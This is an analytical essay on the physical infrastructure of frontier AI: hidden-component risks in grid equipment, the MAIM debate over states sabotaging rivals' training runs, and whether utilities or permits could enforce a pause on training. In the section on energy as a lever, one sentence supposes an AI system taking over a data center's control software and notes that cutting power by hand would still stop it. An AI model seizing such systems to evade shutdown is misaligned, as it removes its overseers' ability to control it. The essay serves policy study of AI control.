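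output voltage = input voltage × (turns in output coil ÷ turns in input coil)

A transformer with 1,000 turns of wire on one side and 100 on the other converts 345 kilovolts to 34.5. This doesn't involve software, so an intruder can't send commands to the coils. Large transformers also have monitors and digital controls, and Andrew Ginter, of Waterfall Security Solutions, told Behr and Vasquez that a tampered monitor could send false reports and interrupt the power. But in 2020 he knew of no public report of malicious software or hardware in transformer components. An owner who distrusts a monitor can disconnect or replace it, which is much quicker than waiting years for a new transformer.

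An inverter needs software to control its output from moment to moment. Many makers keep a remote connection to the inverters they have sold, for updates and diagnosis. Benich and colleagues stress that a maker could use this documented access to change an inverter's settings or disable it. A hidden radio would matter mainly where the owner had blocked that connection with a firewall. Battery storage controllers raise the same problem, as would solid-state transformers if owners adopted them.

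Optical transceivers contain small processors and carry all of a cluster's long-distance traffic. But a module inside a data hall normally connects only to the owner's switches and fiber, so stolen data would still have to leave through a network the owner can monitor, and encryption would make much of it useless. A single failed module looks like an ordinary fault and is easy to replace. Many modules from one maker failing together would be a harder problem, which is a reason to buy from several makers, whatever their nationality.

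### Ranking components or banning them

Benich and colleagues want the government to sort grid technology into three groups based on how urgently the country needs it, how much harm a compromise could do and how much domestic production would help other industries. Components with the most dangerous software would come from American factories under tight control. Those with moderate risk could come from allies, and ordinary hardware could come from anywhere, including China, with some testing.

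Benich and colleagues apply their control groups to components as well as whole products. A battery storage system belongs in the strictest group because of its management software, but its cells are just chemicals in a container and could go in the loosest. Solar panels, which have no software or network connection, need less control than batteries. They also complain that public debate has focused on small household inverters, even though a large inverter at a solar farm controls far more power.

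Some argue that treating all Chinese equipment as a threat slows construction and makes serious warnings less believable. Even the F-35 fighter contains some Chinese parts.

*FCC Confronts Chinese-Produced Power Inverters and Robots* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues that the FCC's July ban on new foreign-made inverters will protect infrastructure from hostile interference before the market expands. The FCC (2026) quoted security agencies as saying that weaknesses in connected inverters "could enable foreign firms to turn off the inverters" or to collect data, but its notice cites no case of tampering. The ban applied to German inverters as well as Chinese ones, and according to the FCC fact sheet, owners could keep the inverters they had.

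Three weeks later the FCC narrowed the ban to inverters that work in parallel with the public grid and can accept a remote connection, wired or wireless. The Pentagon reasoned that an inverter that can't connect to the grid poses only a local risk, which its owner can manage.

That reasoning works for the grid but less well for AI. A campus that runs on its own solar panels and batteries could use inverters that fall outside the narrowed rule. If they failed together, the effect on the public grid would be small, but a gigawatt training run would stop. Benich and colleagues point out a similar gap in federal cybersecurity standards, which cover an estimated 10 to 20% of the American electricity system and mostly miss equipment on the customer's side of the meter.

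Ranking products by their documented components also has a weakness, because the Reuters sources described radios that the documents left out. A battery that looks passive on paper could belong in the strictest group, so ranking works only if somebody opens a sample of the supposedly simple products. That check is much easier than examining millions of lines of inverter software, which is a good argument for spending most of the effort on the software.

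On balance, the ranking approach fits the evidence better. Every well-documented attack on a power system covered here went through networks and control software, and banning conventional transformers would lengthen the industry's worst queue to remove a risk that nobody has publicly shown. Transceivers are harder to judge because they handle all the data but alternatives would take years to build up. Requiring a second supplier and restricting future models would reduce the risk at far less cost than an immediate ban.

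### Mapping and screening the supply chain

Buyers need to know which components they have before they can rank them. The Energy Department wants contracts to require a software bill of materials, which lists every component in a program, and Benich and colleagues favor disclosing the country of origin. Harris and Harris want suppliers to share where their chips come from, especially the small management chips on server boards. One Taiwanese firm, ASPEED, makes about 70% of those, so a map that marked only Chinese parts would miss ASPEED's chips.

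Inspection is harder. If a share p of a product's units contains tampering that an inspector would recognize, the chance of finding at least one among n randomly chosen units is

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of the transceivers in a cluster of 600,000 had been altered, checking 300 at random would find at least one about 95% of the time. If only 60 had been altered, checking 300 would find one about 3% of the time, and a 95% chance would require checking about 30,000. Sampling can therefore detect tampering across a whole product line, but it is likely to miss a few altered units meant for one customer. Large transformers are easier to check because a 500 MW site on the plan of Challa and colleagues has only 24, so the owner could examine the electronics on every one.

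The formula assumes that inspectors can recognize tampering. Harris and Harris say sources told them about techniques that screening would not reliably catch, but they redact further details. A former intelligence official told them that the only guaranteed defense is to control the whole supply chain, from mine to installation. No country can gain that control quickly enough for an AI race.

The FCC already does a kind of screening when makers of banned products apply for conditional approval. Netgear and Amazon have obtained approvals for foreign-made models until October 2027, while the Chinese-founded router maker TP-Link was still waiting in August, according to Tom's Hardware. The FCC's notices describe a review of information that the applicant submits, and don't mention taking devices apart. Such a review can expose a risky owner or supplier but would probably miss a part that the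 applicant doesn't know about.

Screening also helps only if buyers learn the results. Duane Highley, who ran a Colorado utility in 2020, wanted the government to share lists of trusted and suspect suppliers. He said that when utilities asked officials what they knew about threats, they were told to "Google it". Six years later, utilities still don't know what Sandia found in the transformer from Houston. With the findings, they could have avoided years of suspicion about equipment they already owned if the transformer was clean, or learned what to look for if it wasn't.

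## Whether a state could deny a rival its training runs

A state that feared a rival's AI program could attack the rival's data centers or stop selling it the equipment to build more. Most of the debate has been about attack. The debate began with *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, co-founder of the data company Scale AI. They predict that great powers will threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects, and that the threat will keep any of them from racing to superintelligence. They call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the Cold War.

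### The argument for MAIM

A state with sole control of superintelligence might develop weapons that overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents. If it lost control of the system, its rivals would be in danger too. Either way, they have a strong reason to act before the project is finished. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect them to begin with covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks and use military strikes only as a last resort. A government that foresees this should decide that the race isn't worth starting.

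The clearest red line in the proposal, meaning an act that would trigger a response, is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems does AI research without people and designs its own successors. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, stresses that MAIM works by preemption, unlike MAD, which works by retaliation. It compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program.

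The threat works only if the rival can see the project and disrupt it, the delay is long enough to matter, and the rival can bear the escalation that follows. The project's owner must also be unable to hide it, harden it or spread it out.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, considers a simplified case in which the United States leads and China objects. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to disempower it. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would act and delay American AI by at least six months, and if it did, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying the three gives about 25%, which Delaney describes as the chance that these dynamics slow AI by six months or more. But the second estimate already includes the six-month delay, so his figures put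 the chance of that delay at 42%, and the 25% is the chance that the United States also backs down.

### Seeing the project

Frontier data centers are hard to hide, since even outside researchers can track the largest ones from satellite images and permits. Governments with spy satellites should be able to track them better, though China publishes less than American companies do.

A site's size reveals little about its purpose, because the same building could be used to train a model or to answer customers' questions. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold imagines China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and American officials mistaking this for a race to superintelligence. They could also miss a real attempt if it relied on a better algorithm instead of more chips. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised many American policymakers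 in January 2025 because its developers had needed far less infrastructure than their American competitors.

Arnold has three other worries. Progress could be too fast for spies to keep up with, a dozen or more labs are hard to monitor, and spying can itself raise tensions, because an agent who can monitor a project can also steal from it.

False alarms could outnumber real ones even with good intelligence. Suppose a rival has a 5% chance of starting a forbidden project in any year. Suppose also that analysts would catch a project 90% of the time, and would raise a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. Real alarms would then come in 4.5% of years and false ones in 9.5%, so about two alarms in three would be false.

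Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they attribute this to the race, since states without a MAIM doctrine would see just as little and be just as afraid. They say most projections have a recursion taking months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to respond. They also argue that a red line can deter without being precise. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested the exact threshold.

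There is a fair defense of vague threats, but vagueness makes false alarms worse. The line at recursive self-improvement, where AI speeds up its own development, is also blurring. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that the early stages of this feedback loop are arguably already visible, because AI coding agents do so much of the engineering at AI companies. A company can keep reducing the human share of the work without taking any step that looks like a breach.

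David Abecassis argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the remedy proposed by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang is circular. They say the threat of sabotage will win states the right to inspect each other's projects. But a state has to detect a breach before it can credibly threaten to punish one, and without inspections it may not detect any. The paper was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of AI smarter than people.

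### Disrupting it, and for how long

Hendrycks and Khoja say frontier AI is currently easy to sabotage. The hardware costs billions of dollars and gives off too much heat to be housed underground easily, and most labs have lax security. They also say powerful states could block the supply chains for the best AI hardware for months or years.

The damage to Amazon's Gulf data centers supports the claim that sites are exposed. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND doubts that this exposure would let a state stop a rival. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. His objection is strongest if the aim is to halt a rival's whole AI industry, because a single frontier run occupies only one or a few sites.

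A bigger problem is that the delay may be short. A stopped run can resume from its last checkpoint, so an attack would probably delay it by a year or more only if the site lost heavy equipment and had no spare. Abecassis notes that developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and go back to an earlier copy. He doubts that any attack would reach all of a rival's computers. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have.

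Abecassis has also seen the problem in tabletop exercises, where players act out an AI race. American and Chinese players routinely sabotaged each other's projects, but both sides continued at a slower pace. He admits the sample is small. Quantitative estimates also put the delay at a few years, with no lasting denial, if the target is determined to continue.

Hendrycks and Khoja don't dispute this. They want MAIM to hold off superintelligence for some years, until states can reach a verifiable agreement, and for that purpose a delay has to be long enough to negotiate in. A state that only wants to avoid falling behind needs a shorter delay. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* estimated in April 2025 that China was about six months behind the United States, so a six-month setback to the American leader would have closed the gap.

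### Whether the threat of delay deters anyone

RAND's first critique of MAIM, which Mazarr wrote with two colleagues, pointed out that a state that halts its own AI project loses about as much as one whose rival sabotages it. On that view the threat gives a government little reason to stop. A simple comparison shows when it would. Racing pays if

(1 − q) × V − q × C > S

Here q is the chance that sabotage succeeds, V is the value of finishing first, C is the loss from an attack beyond the project itself, and S is the value of stopping. If S and C are both zero, racing is worthwhile unless sabotage is certain to succeed. If S is zero and C is a quarter of V, the threat of sabotage deters racing only when q is above 80%. If C equals V, that threshold falls to 50%.

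One way to strengthen the threat is to raise C by threatening things other than the AI project. Abecassis expects that MAIM would have to do this, which would turn a fairly stable threat to block a project into a more dangerous threat to punish a country. The other way is to raise S by having both states stop together, so that neither has to fear the other's superintelligence. If a joint halt were worth half as much as winning, a 50% chance of sabotage would deter even with no extra cost.

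The formula overstates how well MAIM deters, because it treats a sabotaged project as lost. A project that is only delayed still has some value to its owner, so deterring the owner takes a higher q or C. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat burdens a state that wants to race even if nobody carries it out, because the state has to spend time and money on protection. They also think that a state that ignores warnings would reveal its intentions and so justify stronger measures.

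### Who could bear the escalation

China and the United States both have nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They suspect China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Governments also regard training an AI model as normal business, while they regard a missile strike on a data center as an outrage.

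Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a bid for total dominance through superintelligence is close to an act of war, and that norms will change once security officials understand the stakes. They say mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. The Iranian precedent they cite is weak support, though, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The two countries that hosted Amazon's damaged data centers had none either.

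Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a government might do so again if a rival's AI was clearly improving itself very quickly. Delaney adds that attacks on data centers would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

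Burdette and Demelash's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* (2025), a RAND study, considers three scenarios for preventive military action and finds the probability of war low in absolute terms. It finds an attack relatively more likely when a state wants to preserve its own monopoly on human-level AI than when it wants to prevent someone else's. In MAIM, the state that is behind makes the threats, but if Burdette and Demelash are right, the leader may be more dangerous.

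Critics of MAIM and its proponents also disagree about whether a victim needs to know who attacked it. Wildeford and Delaney list clear attribution among the features that made nuclear deterrence work. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM can do without it, because the risk of sabotage deters whoever is behind it. That may be true of the threat in general, but they also want the lower rungs of the ladder to signal a rival's growing discomfort, which an anonymous act does poorly. Large training runs fail every few hours from ordinary causes, so a company whose run crashed once more than usual would look for a fault such as a bad cable. A warning would have to be conspicuous to be recognized, and conspicuous acts carry the most risk of retaliation.

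In the comments under Wildeford and Delaney's article, one defender of the paper conceded that limited visibility and doubts about whether sabotage would work make MAIM less stable than MAD, but thought neither was a serious problem while security is poor and there are few frontier data centers.

### Hiding, hardening and spreading out

Large sites are hard to hide and hard to cool because all the power they draw comes out as heat. It is more practical to split training across several data centers, as Google did with Gemini Ultra. Wildeford and Delaney think that distributed training and underground sites could make a project much harder to disrupt.

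New fiber routes and spare transformers take years to obtain, which supports Hendrycks and Khoja's view that a racing state would lose some of its lead by protecting its training runs. But companies are already adding campuses, on-site turbines and second fiber routes for commercial reasons.

Backup power equipment creates a problem for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to avoid protecting AI projects in ways that others could see as a drastic escalation, and Hendrycks and Khoja would treat heavy protection, combined with a refusal to negotiate, as evidence of hostile intent. But a prudent owner would also buy a second substation or a spare transformer to guard against accidents. A foreign government would struggle to tell whether the owner was preparing for accidents or for sabotage, and few American companies would leave a site fragile to reassure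 Beijing.

In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer deterrence to a race, but they consider deterrence dangerously unstable if it rests only on the threat of ballistic missiles. That would happen if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other lesser forms of sabotage.

Mazarr draws the opposite conclusion from the same difficulty. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI programs, and to disperse, conceal and protect their own so that an attack would be pointless. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment will justify a preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also from RAND, likewise want a more resilient AI sector, to avoid disaster on the path to human-level AI whatever course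 it takes.

These proposals depend on Mazarr's forecast of gradual progress. If one country could pull far ahead within months, a well-protected project would frighten its rivals more than an exposed one. The evidence about equipment doesn't help us judge that forecast, but it does show that ordinary business reasons are making the largest American projects harder to disrupt. A strategy that relies on their staying easy to disrupt will probably weaken with time.

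### Denial by withholding supply

A state can also try to deny a rival its training runs by refusing to sell it equipment. The comparison below assumes the target is a large country with many sites.

| | Withholding supply | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Sites affected | Planned or expanding ones | Running ones too |
| Start of the effect | Months later, as stocks run out | At once |
| Ways to adapt | Other suppliers, higher bids | Repairs, spares, moving the run |
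| Main cost to the state using it | Lost sales, counter-controls | Retaliation, possibly war |
| Ease of reversal | Sales can resume | Equipment stays destroyed |

A running site that can't expand falls behind as others grow. If two rivals start with equal sites and one doubles its site every ten months, then after 20 months a model that takes 100 days to train at the larger site would take 400 days at the other with the same chips.

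A site that cannot add power because of a transformer shortage could still install newer chips that do more computing per megawatt. A shortage of optical transceivers would be harder to get around, since faster chips usually need faster links. The owner could also combine several existing sites for one run, or divert capacity from serving customers.

This slowness makes withholding equipment a poor response to an intelligence recursion. The AI systems doing the research would run in existing data centers, so a halt in transformer sales would come too late to affect them. Withholding fits better with Abecassis's alternative to MAIM. He wants red lines drawn much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the gathering of large amounts of computing power in one place, because governments can monitor those more easily. Withholding could slow that gathering, but it would also delay other benefits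 of AI.

An early embargo also rests on thinner evidence, because a government would have to stop sales years before the project it feared, when its exporters could fairly call the danger speculative. The threat of an embargo also weakens with use, because buyers look for other suppliers as soon as it becomes credible. American users of Chinese gallium began doing so before China's ban took effect.

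Timothy Clancy of the University of Maryland and Asmeret Naugle of Sandia National Laboratories point out in *AI Sovereignty* (2026) that a foreign state could also slow construction by stirring up existing local resentment of data centers and the power and water projects that serve them. In their qualitative model, each state expands its own electricity, water, chips and skilled workforce while trying to degrade its rival's. They give no example of a state stirring up such resentment, but local opposition already delays American projects without foreign help, and a campaign of this kind would be cheap and easy to deny.

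### What the United States and China could withhold

In Clancy and Naugle's model, both countries have the same options, and their choice depends partly on natural advantages such as cheap electricity or access to chip factories. In reality, those advantages are very uneven.

The United States has little electrical equipment that it could usefully withhold from China. China makes its own transformers and batteries, generates little electricity from gas and has power to spare. Its AI companies are limited by a shortage of advanced chips, so taking away some of their power equipment would do little to slow them.

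The exception is the signal processors and lasers that Chinese transceiver makers buy from American firms. But Chinese data centers mostly use slower modules, so stopping those sales would mainly hurt Chinese exporters and their customers, many of whom are American.

China has more to withhold from the United States, chiefly optical transceivers, storage batteries, gallium and the large transformers that some developers buy. An embargo on all of these would slow the growth of American computing capacity for a year or two, and shortages of some products would last longer.

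A Chinese cutoff of equipment exports probably wouldn't stop the largest American training runs, because the richest companies could outbid everyone else for equipment from other countries. Smaller cloud companies and utilities would run short first. China would gain on the United States in total computing power, but American companies could still train frontier models.

Restricting these exports would matter more to China if the AI race were close, and it would be more useful for bargaining than for stopping American training runs. Threatening to slow American data center expansion would be less risky than threatening to attack the data centers, and Washington would be more likely to believe it. Restricting exports would also lose China its best customers for transceivers and invite tighter controls on chips, which China needs far more than the United States needs Chinese batteries.

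Russia has no such choice because it is at most a minor maker of this equipment. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage others' projects because it can't otherwise compete in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state with a weak AI program might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting the leading programs or stealing from them.

China's motive is weaker for now. Mazarr reports that most accounts of official Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition with no approaching moment of defeat, in which using AI matters as much as having the best model. To hold back the American sites due to open in 2028, Beijing would have to stop selling equipment in 2026 or 2027, before it had much evidence of the danger.

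## Whether power and equipment could enforce a pause

Utilities and regulators already decide who gets a large grid connection and on what terms. Without sabotage or an embargo, a government could use these powers to enforce a pause within its own borders, meaning an agreed or imposed halt to training above some scale. Texas, New York and hundreds of American towns restricted data centers in 2025 and 2026. They weren't trying to limit AI training, but their rules are the best evidence of what such powers can stop.

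### Switching off large users in Texas

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025, deals with data centers and other very large users of electricity. Its main emergency provision concerns firm load shed, the deliberate blackouts that a grid operator orders when supply can't meet demand. Utilities must plan how they would cut off each large customer on the high-voltage network and install the necessary equipment before the customer connects. According to *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*, a guide by the law firm Butler Snow, this applies to all noncritical customers at that voltage who connect after December 31, 2025. Any part of OpenAI's Abilene campus that connected earlier is therefore exempt.

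Sites of 75 MW or more must also report backup generators that can carry at least half of their demand. Once the grid operator has exhausted nearly all its other reserves, it can order sites with such generators to run them or use less power. A new site of that size also needs state approval to draw power directly from an existing power plant, and regulators can require it to use less during emergencies. If regulators miss their deadlines, which total about six months, the plan goes ahead. A voluntary program also pays large users to cut demand, as Utility Dive explains. Developers must disclose whether they have made a similar request elsewhere in Texas, but not what their computers will do.

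The emergency powers last only as long as the shortage. The February 2021 blackouts, the worst Texas has had, lasted about three days and would have delayed a training run by about as long.

From 2026, new campuses on the Texas high-voltage grid come with equipment that lets the utility cut off their power. This equipment would be more useful for a pause than the emergency powers, but using it to stop a training run would take another law, because the current law covers only grid emergencies.

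### Pausing construction

New York became the first state to pause large data centers statewide when Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62 on July 14, 2026. The order freezes state environmental permits for building or expanding any data center that can use 50 MW or more. According to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026), the order exempts applications the state had already accepted as complete and doesn't affect local permits. The freeze lasts until the state finishes a study of the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and neighbors. Hochul expects that to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline (Foley & Lardner, *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting*, 2026).

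Dalban (2026) reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* that a stricter bill, with some rules for sites as small as 1 MW, was still on its way to Hochul in early December. The bill would spare projects already under construction.

New York's order exempts data centers used mainly for research, education, medicine or manufacturing, and it exempts Empire AI, the state's AI computing consortium, by name. A pause on AI training would need almost the opposite exemptions, because training a frontier model is arguably research.

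New York's 50 MW threshold is also too high to enforce a pause. At Epoch AI's ratio of 2.44 watts of site power per GPU watt, 50 MW would power about 17,000 of the GPUs in Nvidia's GB200 servers, at up to 1,200 watts per GPU. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on up to 16,384 older GPUs, and the newer ones are rated about two and a half times as fast. A site just under the threshold could therefore repeat that run in less than half the time.

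Texas also paused data center permits for about eight weeks. On September 21, Governor Abbott widened a moratorium on data center approvals to include environmental permits, the latest of several moves to slow construction before the November election (Cobler, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*, 2026). The pause was to last until the state completed an audit, and grid managers wanted figures on the projects' energy and water use (Texas Public Radio, *Gov. Abbott orders TCEQ to pause environmental permits for data centers*, 2026).

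Within a month, two watchdog groups had found 35 permitting actions that regulators took after the order (Baddour, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*, 2026). The environmental agency said it was complying (Foxhall, *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits*, 2026). It then suspended stormwater approvals for data center construction, but air emissions certifications seemed to continue as before (Larned, *TCEQ suspends stormwater approvals, other data center-related reviews appear unchanged*, 2026). By November 18 the state was reviewing permits again (Scripps News, *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, 2026).

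The governor and his agency evidently had trouble deciding which permits the pause covered. Officials enforcing a pause on AI would have the same problem, and would also have to define what counts as training.

### How much the local bans have stopped

Most restrictions are local. Scripps News' *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) counted nearly 500 towns, cities and counties with a moratorium or ban in October. A tracker described in Interconnected's *Fear of AI Bubble Could Pop the Bubble* had only 183 active moratoriums in the summer, up from 55 in April, so the total depends heavily on the date and on what is counted. On November 3, voters favored limits in 40 of 41 local contests, and the results included five full bans and twelve partial ones (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). Four Ohio communities banned data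 centers that use more than 25 MW. Voters worried about water, electricity, noise and land (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

Local moratoriums have so far delayed little construction. A project-by-project audit by SemiAnalysis found that about 21 GW of planned capacity lies in areas with moratoriums, but only about 2.3 GW, in three projects, is likely to be late. That equals about 6% of the 38 GW that SemiAnalysis expects to open in 2027. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports that the other moratoriums did not cover the site or the permit, or came at the wrong time. The audit leaves out the Texas pause, and it measures rules that towns wrote quickly and for reasons other than pausing AI. A national government that set out to stop construction could close most of the gaps in these rules.

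State legislators have proposed more restrictions on data centers than they have passed. *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that by July, fourteen legislatures had bills to restrict new data centers, and Maine's had approved a statewide moratorium that the governor vetoed. The bill most directly aimed at AI is in Vermont and would pause AI data centers of 100 MW or more until 2030, according to the Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud*. It has been introduced but not passed, and it would restrict where companies can build, not what they can train.

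### The case for energy as a lever

A gigawatt campus is tied to its substation, whereas a model can be copied across a border in seconds and a chip smuggled across in a day. The campus's owner needs permission from a utility, an environmental agency and usually a local council, which have staff, legal powers and experience rejecting applications. Governments could attach AI conditions to those permissions. For example, a company that wanted a 500 MW connection might have to declare whether it will train frontier models there, who its customers are and how fast it can shut down.

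Some governments already set conditions on new data centers. Ireland expects them to bring new generating capacity, and Singapore makes developers compete for a fixed allowance of data center power.

Quebec's public utility, Hydro-Québec, has a special rate for cryptocurrency mining above 50 kilowatts. Under this rate, the utility can make miners cut their demand to 5% of its recent peak at two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. Customers who asked for power for another purpose and then used it for mining can face extra connection costs. Terms like these would delay a frontier run by twelve and a half days at most, but they show that a utility can treat computers differently depending on what they are used for.

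Energy controls would also fail for different reasons than other controls. Someone with smuggled chips would still need electricity to run them. If an AI system had taken over the software that runs a data center, a utility worker could still cut the power by opening a breaker by hand, unless the site had its own power plant.

### Why a limit on power would leak

Rules on new construction don't affect data centers that are already running. Stopping those would take an order to disconnect them or cap their power demand, and American utilities have few grounds for doing either. They can cut off a customer over unpaid bills, dangerous wiring or a grid emergency, but not for training an AI model.

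Inspectors also can't tell from an electricity bill what the power is for. Quebec has an easier task with bitcoin mining, because most mining machines can't do anything else, while the same GPUs can train a model one week and answer customers' questions the next. A cap on a site's power would restrict both uses unless inspectors could tell them apart in some other way.

Better chips are a larger problem if the pause is long. The amount of computation in a training run is

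computation = power used by the chips × computation per unit of energy × time

A power limit caps the power a training run can use, but not the run's length or the chips' efficiency. If each year's chips do 40% more computation per unit of energy than the previous year's, which is roughly the recent trend, then after five years a run of the same length on the same power would do 5.4 times as much computation.

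Developers also keep finding algorithms that need less computation for the same result. Researchers have estimated that the computation language models need falls to about a third each year. If that continued alongside gains in hardware efficiency, a fixed supply of power would support 4.2 times as much effective training after one year and nearly 18 times as much after two. To hold new models at a constant level of capability, regulators would have to cut the power limit by about three quarters each year.

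The true gain would be smaller, because owners don't replace all their chips every year and the limit would also slow the search for better algorithms, which requires computing power. A limit on operations instead of megawatts would cancel the gain from better chips but not the gain from better algorithms. Stopping sales of new chips would also cancel the gain from better chips.

Builders can also go elsewhere. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* argues that slowing construction won't end the demand for computing power. In May, New York had nearly 12 GW of large projects waiting for a grid connection, and their developers can apply in other states.

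Moving to on-site generation avoids some rules but not others. New York's threshold is based on the electricity a site can use, whatever the source. The Texas approval rule for direct power deals applies only to power plants that were already registered in September 2025, so a developer who builds a new plant avoids it. Gas plants need air permits, which are probably the strongest existing control on them. Air certifications seemed to continue during the Texas pause, which is therefore a more serious gap than continued stormwater approvals would have been.

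### What happened to bitcoin miners

China's crackdown on bitcoin mining in 2021 was close to a test of power controls on computing. In June, Sichuan province told power companies to stop supplying bitcoin mines, and in September the national government banned mining. China's recorded share of world mining fell from more than 40% that spring to zero in July. It was back above a fifth by September because some miners had continued in secret or restarted. Others moved to the United States and to Kazakhstan, whose grid operator cut them off in January 2022 when electricity ran short. World mining had recovered to its earlier level by around the end of 2021.

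AI companies would find it harder than cryptocurrency miners did to restart in secret or move abroad. Miners could load their machines onto trucks and run them at small, scattered sites with an ordinary internet connection. Frontier training needs hundreds of megawatts at one site, or spread across several sites with fast links between them, so a secret restart is much less likely. Moving abroad would take years instead of months, but a company could start new sites abroad while its old ones stood idle.

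The Chinese government owns the main grid companies, so it could probably cut power to its own AI developers faster than Washington could cut power to American ones. But foreign governments might not believe it had done so.

### Costs to everyone else

Most large campuses have their own substation, so a utility can disconnect a campus without blacking out its neighbors. It would have to reduce the load gradually, because the sudden loss of a gigawatt or more disturbs the grid, as the Virginia events did. A shutdown can also affect people who rely on services hosted at the site, as the banking failures after the Gulf strikes showed. A campus that only trains models has few outside customers, but a cloud site may also host hospital records.

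Licensing equipment would do wider harm. Utilities need the same large transformers as AI companies, so requiring a license for every sale would slow repairs to the public grid. Requiring one only for sales to data centers would spare utilities, but brokers could buy units and resell them to data centers. Existing American equipment rules, such as the August order on Chinese grid equipment and the FCC's Covered List, don't depend on how the buyer will use the equipment, so the government would need new rules to enforce a pause this way.

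### Chips compared with power

| | Grid power | Transformers and similar equipment | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could refuse | Each country's own utilities and regulators | Makers in many countries | A handful of chip firms and their governments |
| Running sites | Stop at once, unless they have their own power | Carry on until a part fails | Carry on |
| Gains from newer chips | Continue | Continue | Stop |
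| Others harmed | The site's other customers | Utilities and households | Other users of AI chips |

Chip production is far more concentrated than electricity generation. A few governments acting together could stop sales of advanced chips worldwide, but no group of governments controls the world's power plants. Chip controls also do less harm to bystanders than transformer licenses would, since few households or hospitals buy AI chips directly.

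Chip controls are weak against the millions of chips already in use. A government can reach those only if it can locate and inspect them, or cut power to the buildings that house them. Cutting power is quicker than chip controls, which are better suited to a halt that lasts for years.

### Power in proposals for a halt

Proposals for a halt have given power a small role. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of MIRI propose an Off Switch, the technical, legal and institutional means to stop AI development on demand. They want it to lead to a global moratorium that could last for decades. Their roughly 400 research questions include how governments could use controls on specialized chips to sustain a moratorium, and what computing power they would still need to monitor. Other levers appear only as an open question.

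The red lines Abecassis proposes also concern chips and computing power. The 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause asked governments to track large pools of computing power but didn't mention electricity.

The emphasis on chips makes sense for a moratorium lasting decades. If chipmakers kept improving the energy efficiency of their chips by 40% a year, a fixed power limit would allow 29 times as much computation after ten years.

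Power is more useful in the first weeks of a pause, when the chips are already installed and inspectors haven't yet counted them. Utilities could disconnect the largest known sites while governments set up slower controls. That would require a legal basis, a list of sites, rules for on-site plants and a plan for any hospitals that depend on the same buildings. Governments would have to prepare these in advance, because a frontier training run can finish before most legislatures could pass a law.

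## What power, heat and construction reveal to inspectors

A government can disconnect or inspect only the data centers it knows about. The largest are easy to find, because their cooling equipment and substations stand outdoors and their builders need permits. Outsiders can also estimate these sites' computing capacity. They can't tell what the chips are doing, though, and a site a hundredth the size of the largest might escape notice.

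### Signs visible from outside

Epoch AI looks for three features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators, and a substation. Images with a resolution of 50 centimeters per pixel are sharp enough to show them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. The features vary by country. In China, for instance, the substation is often indoors.

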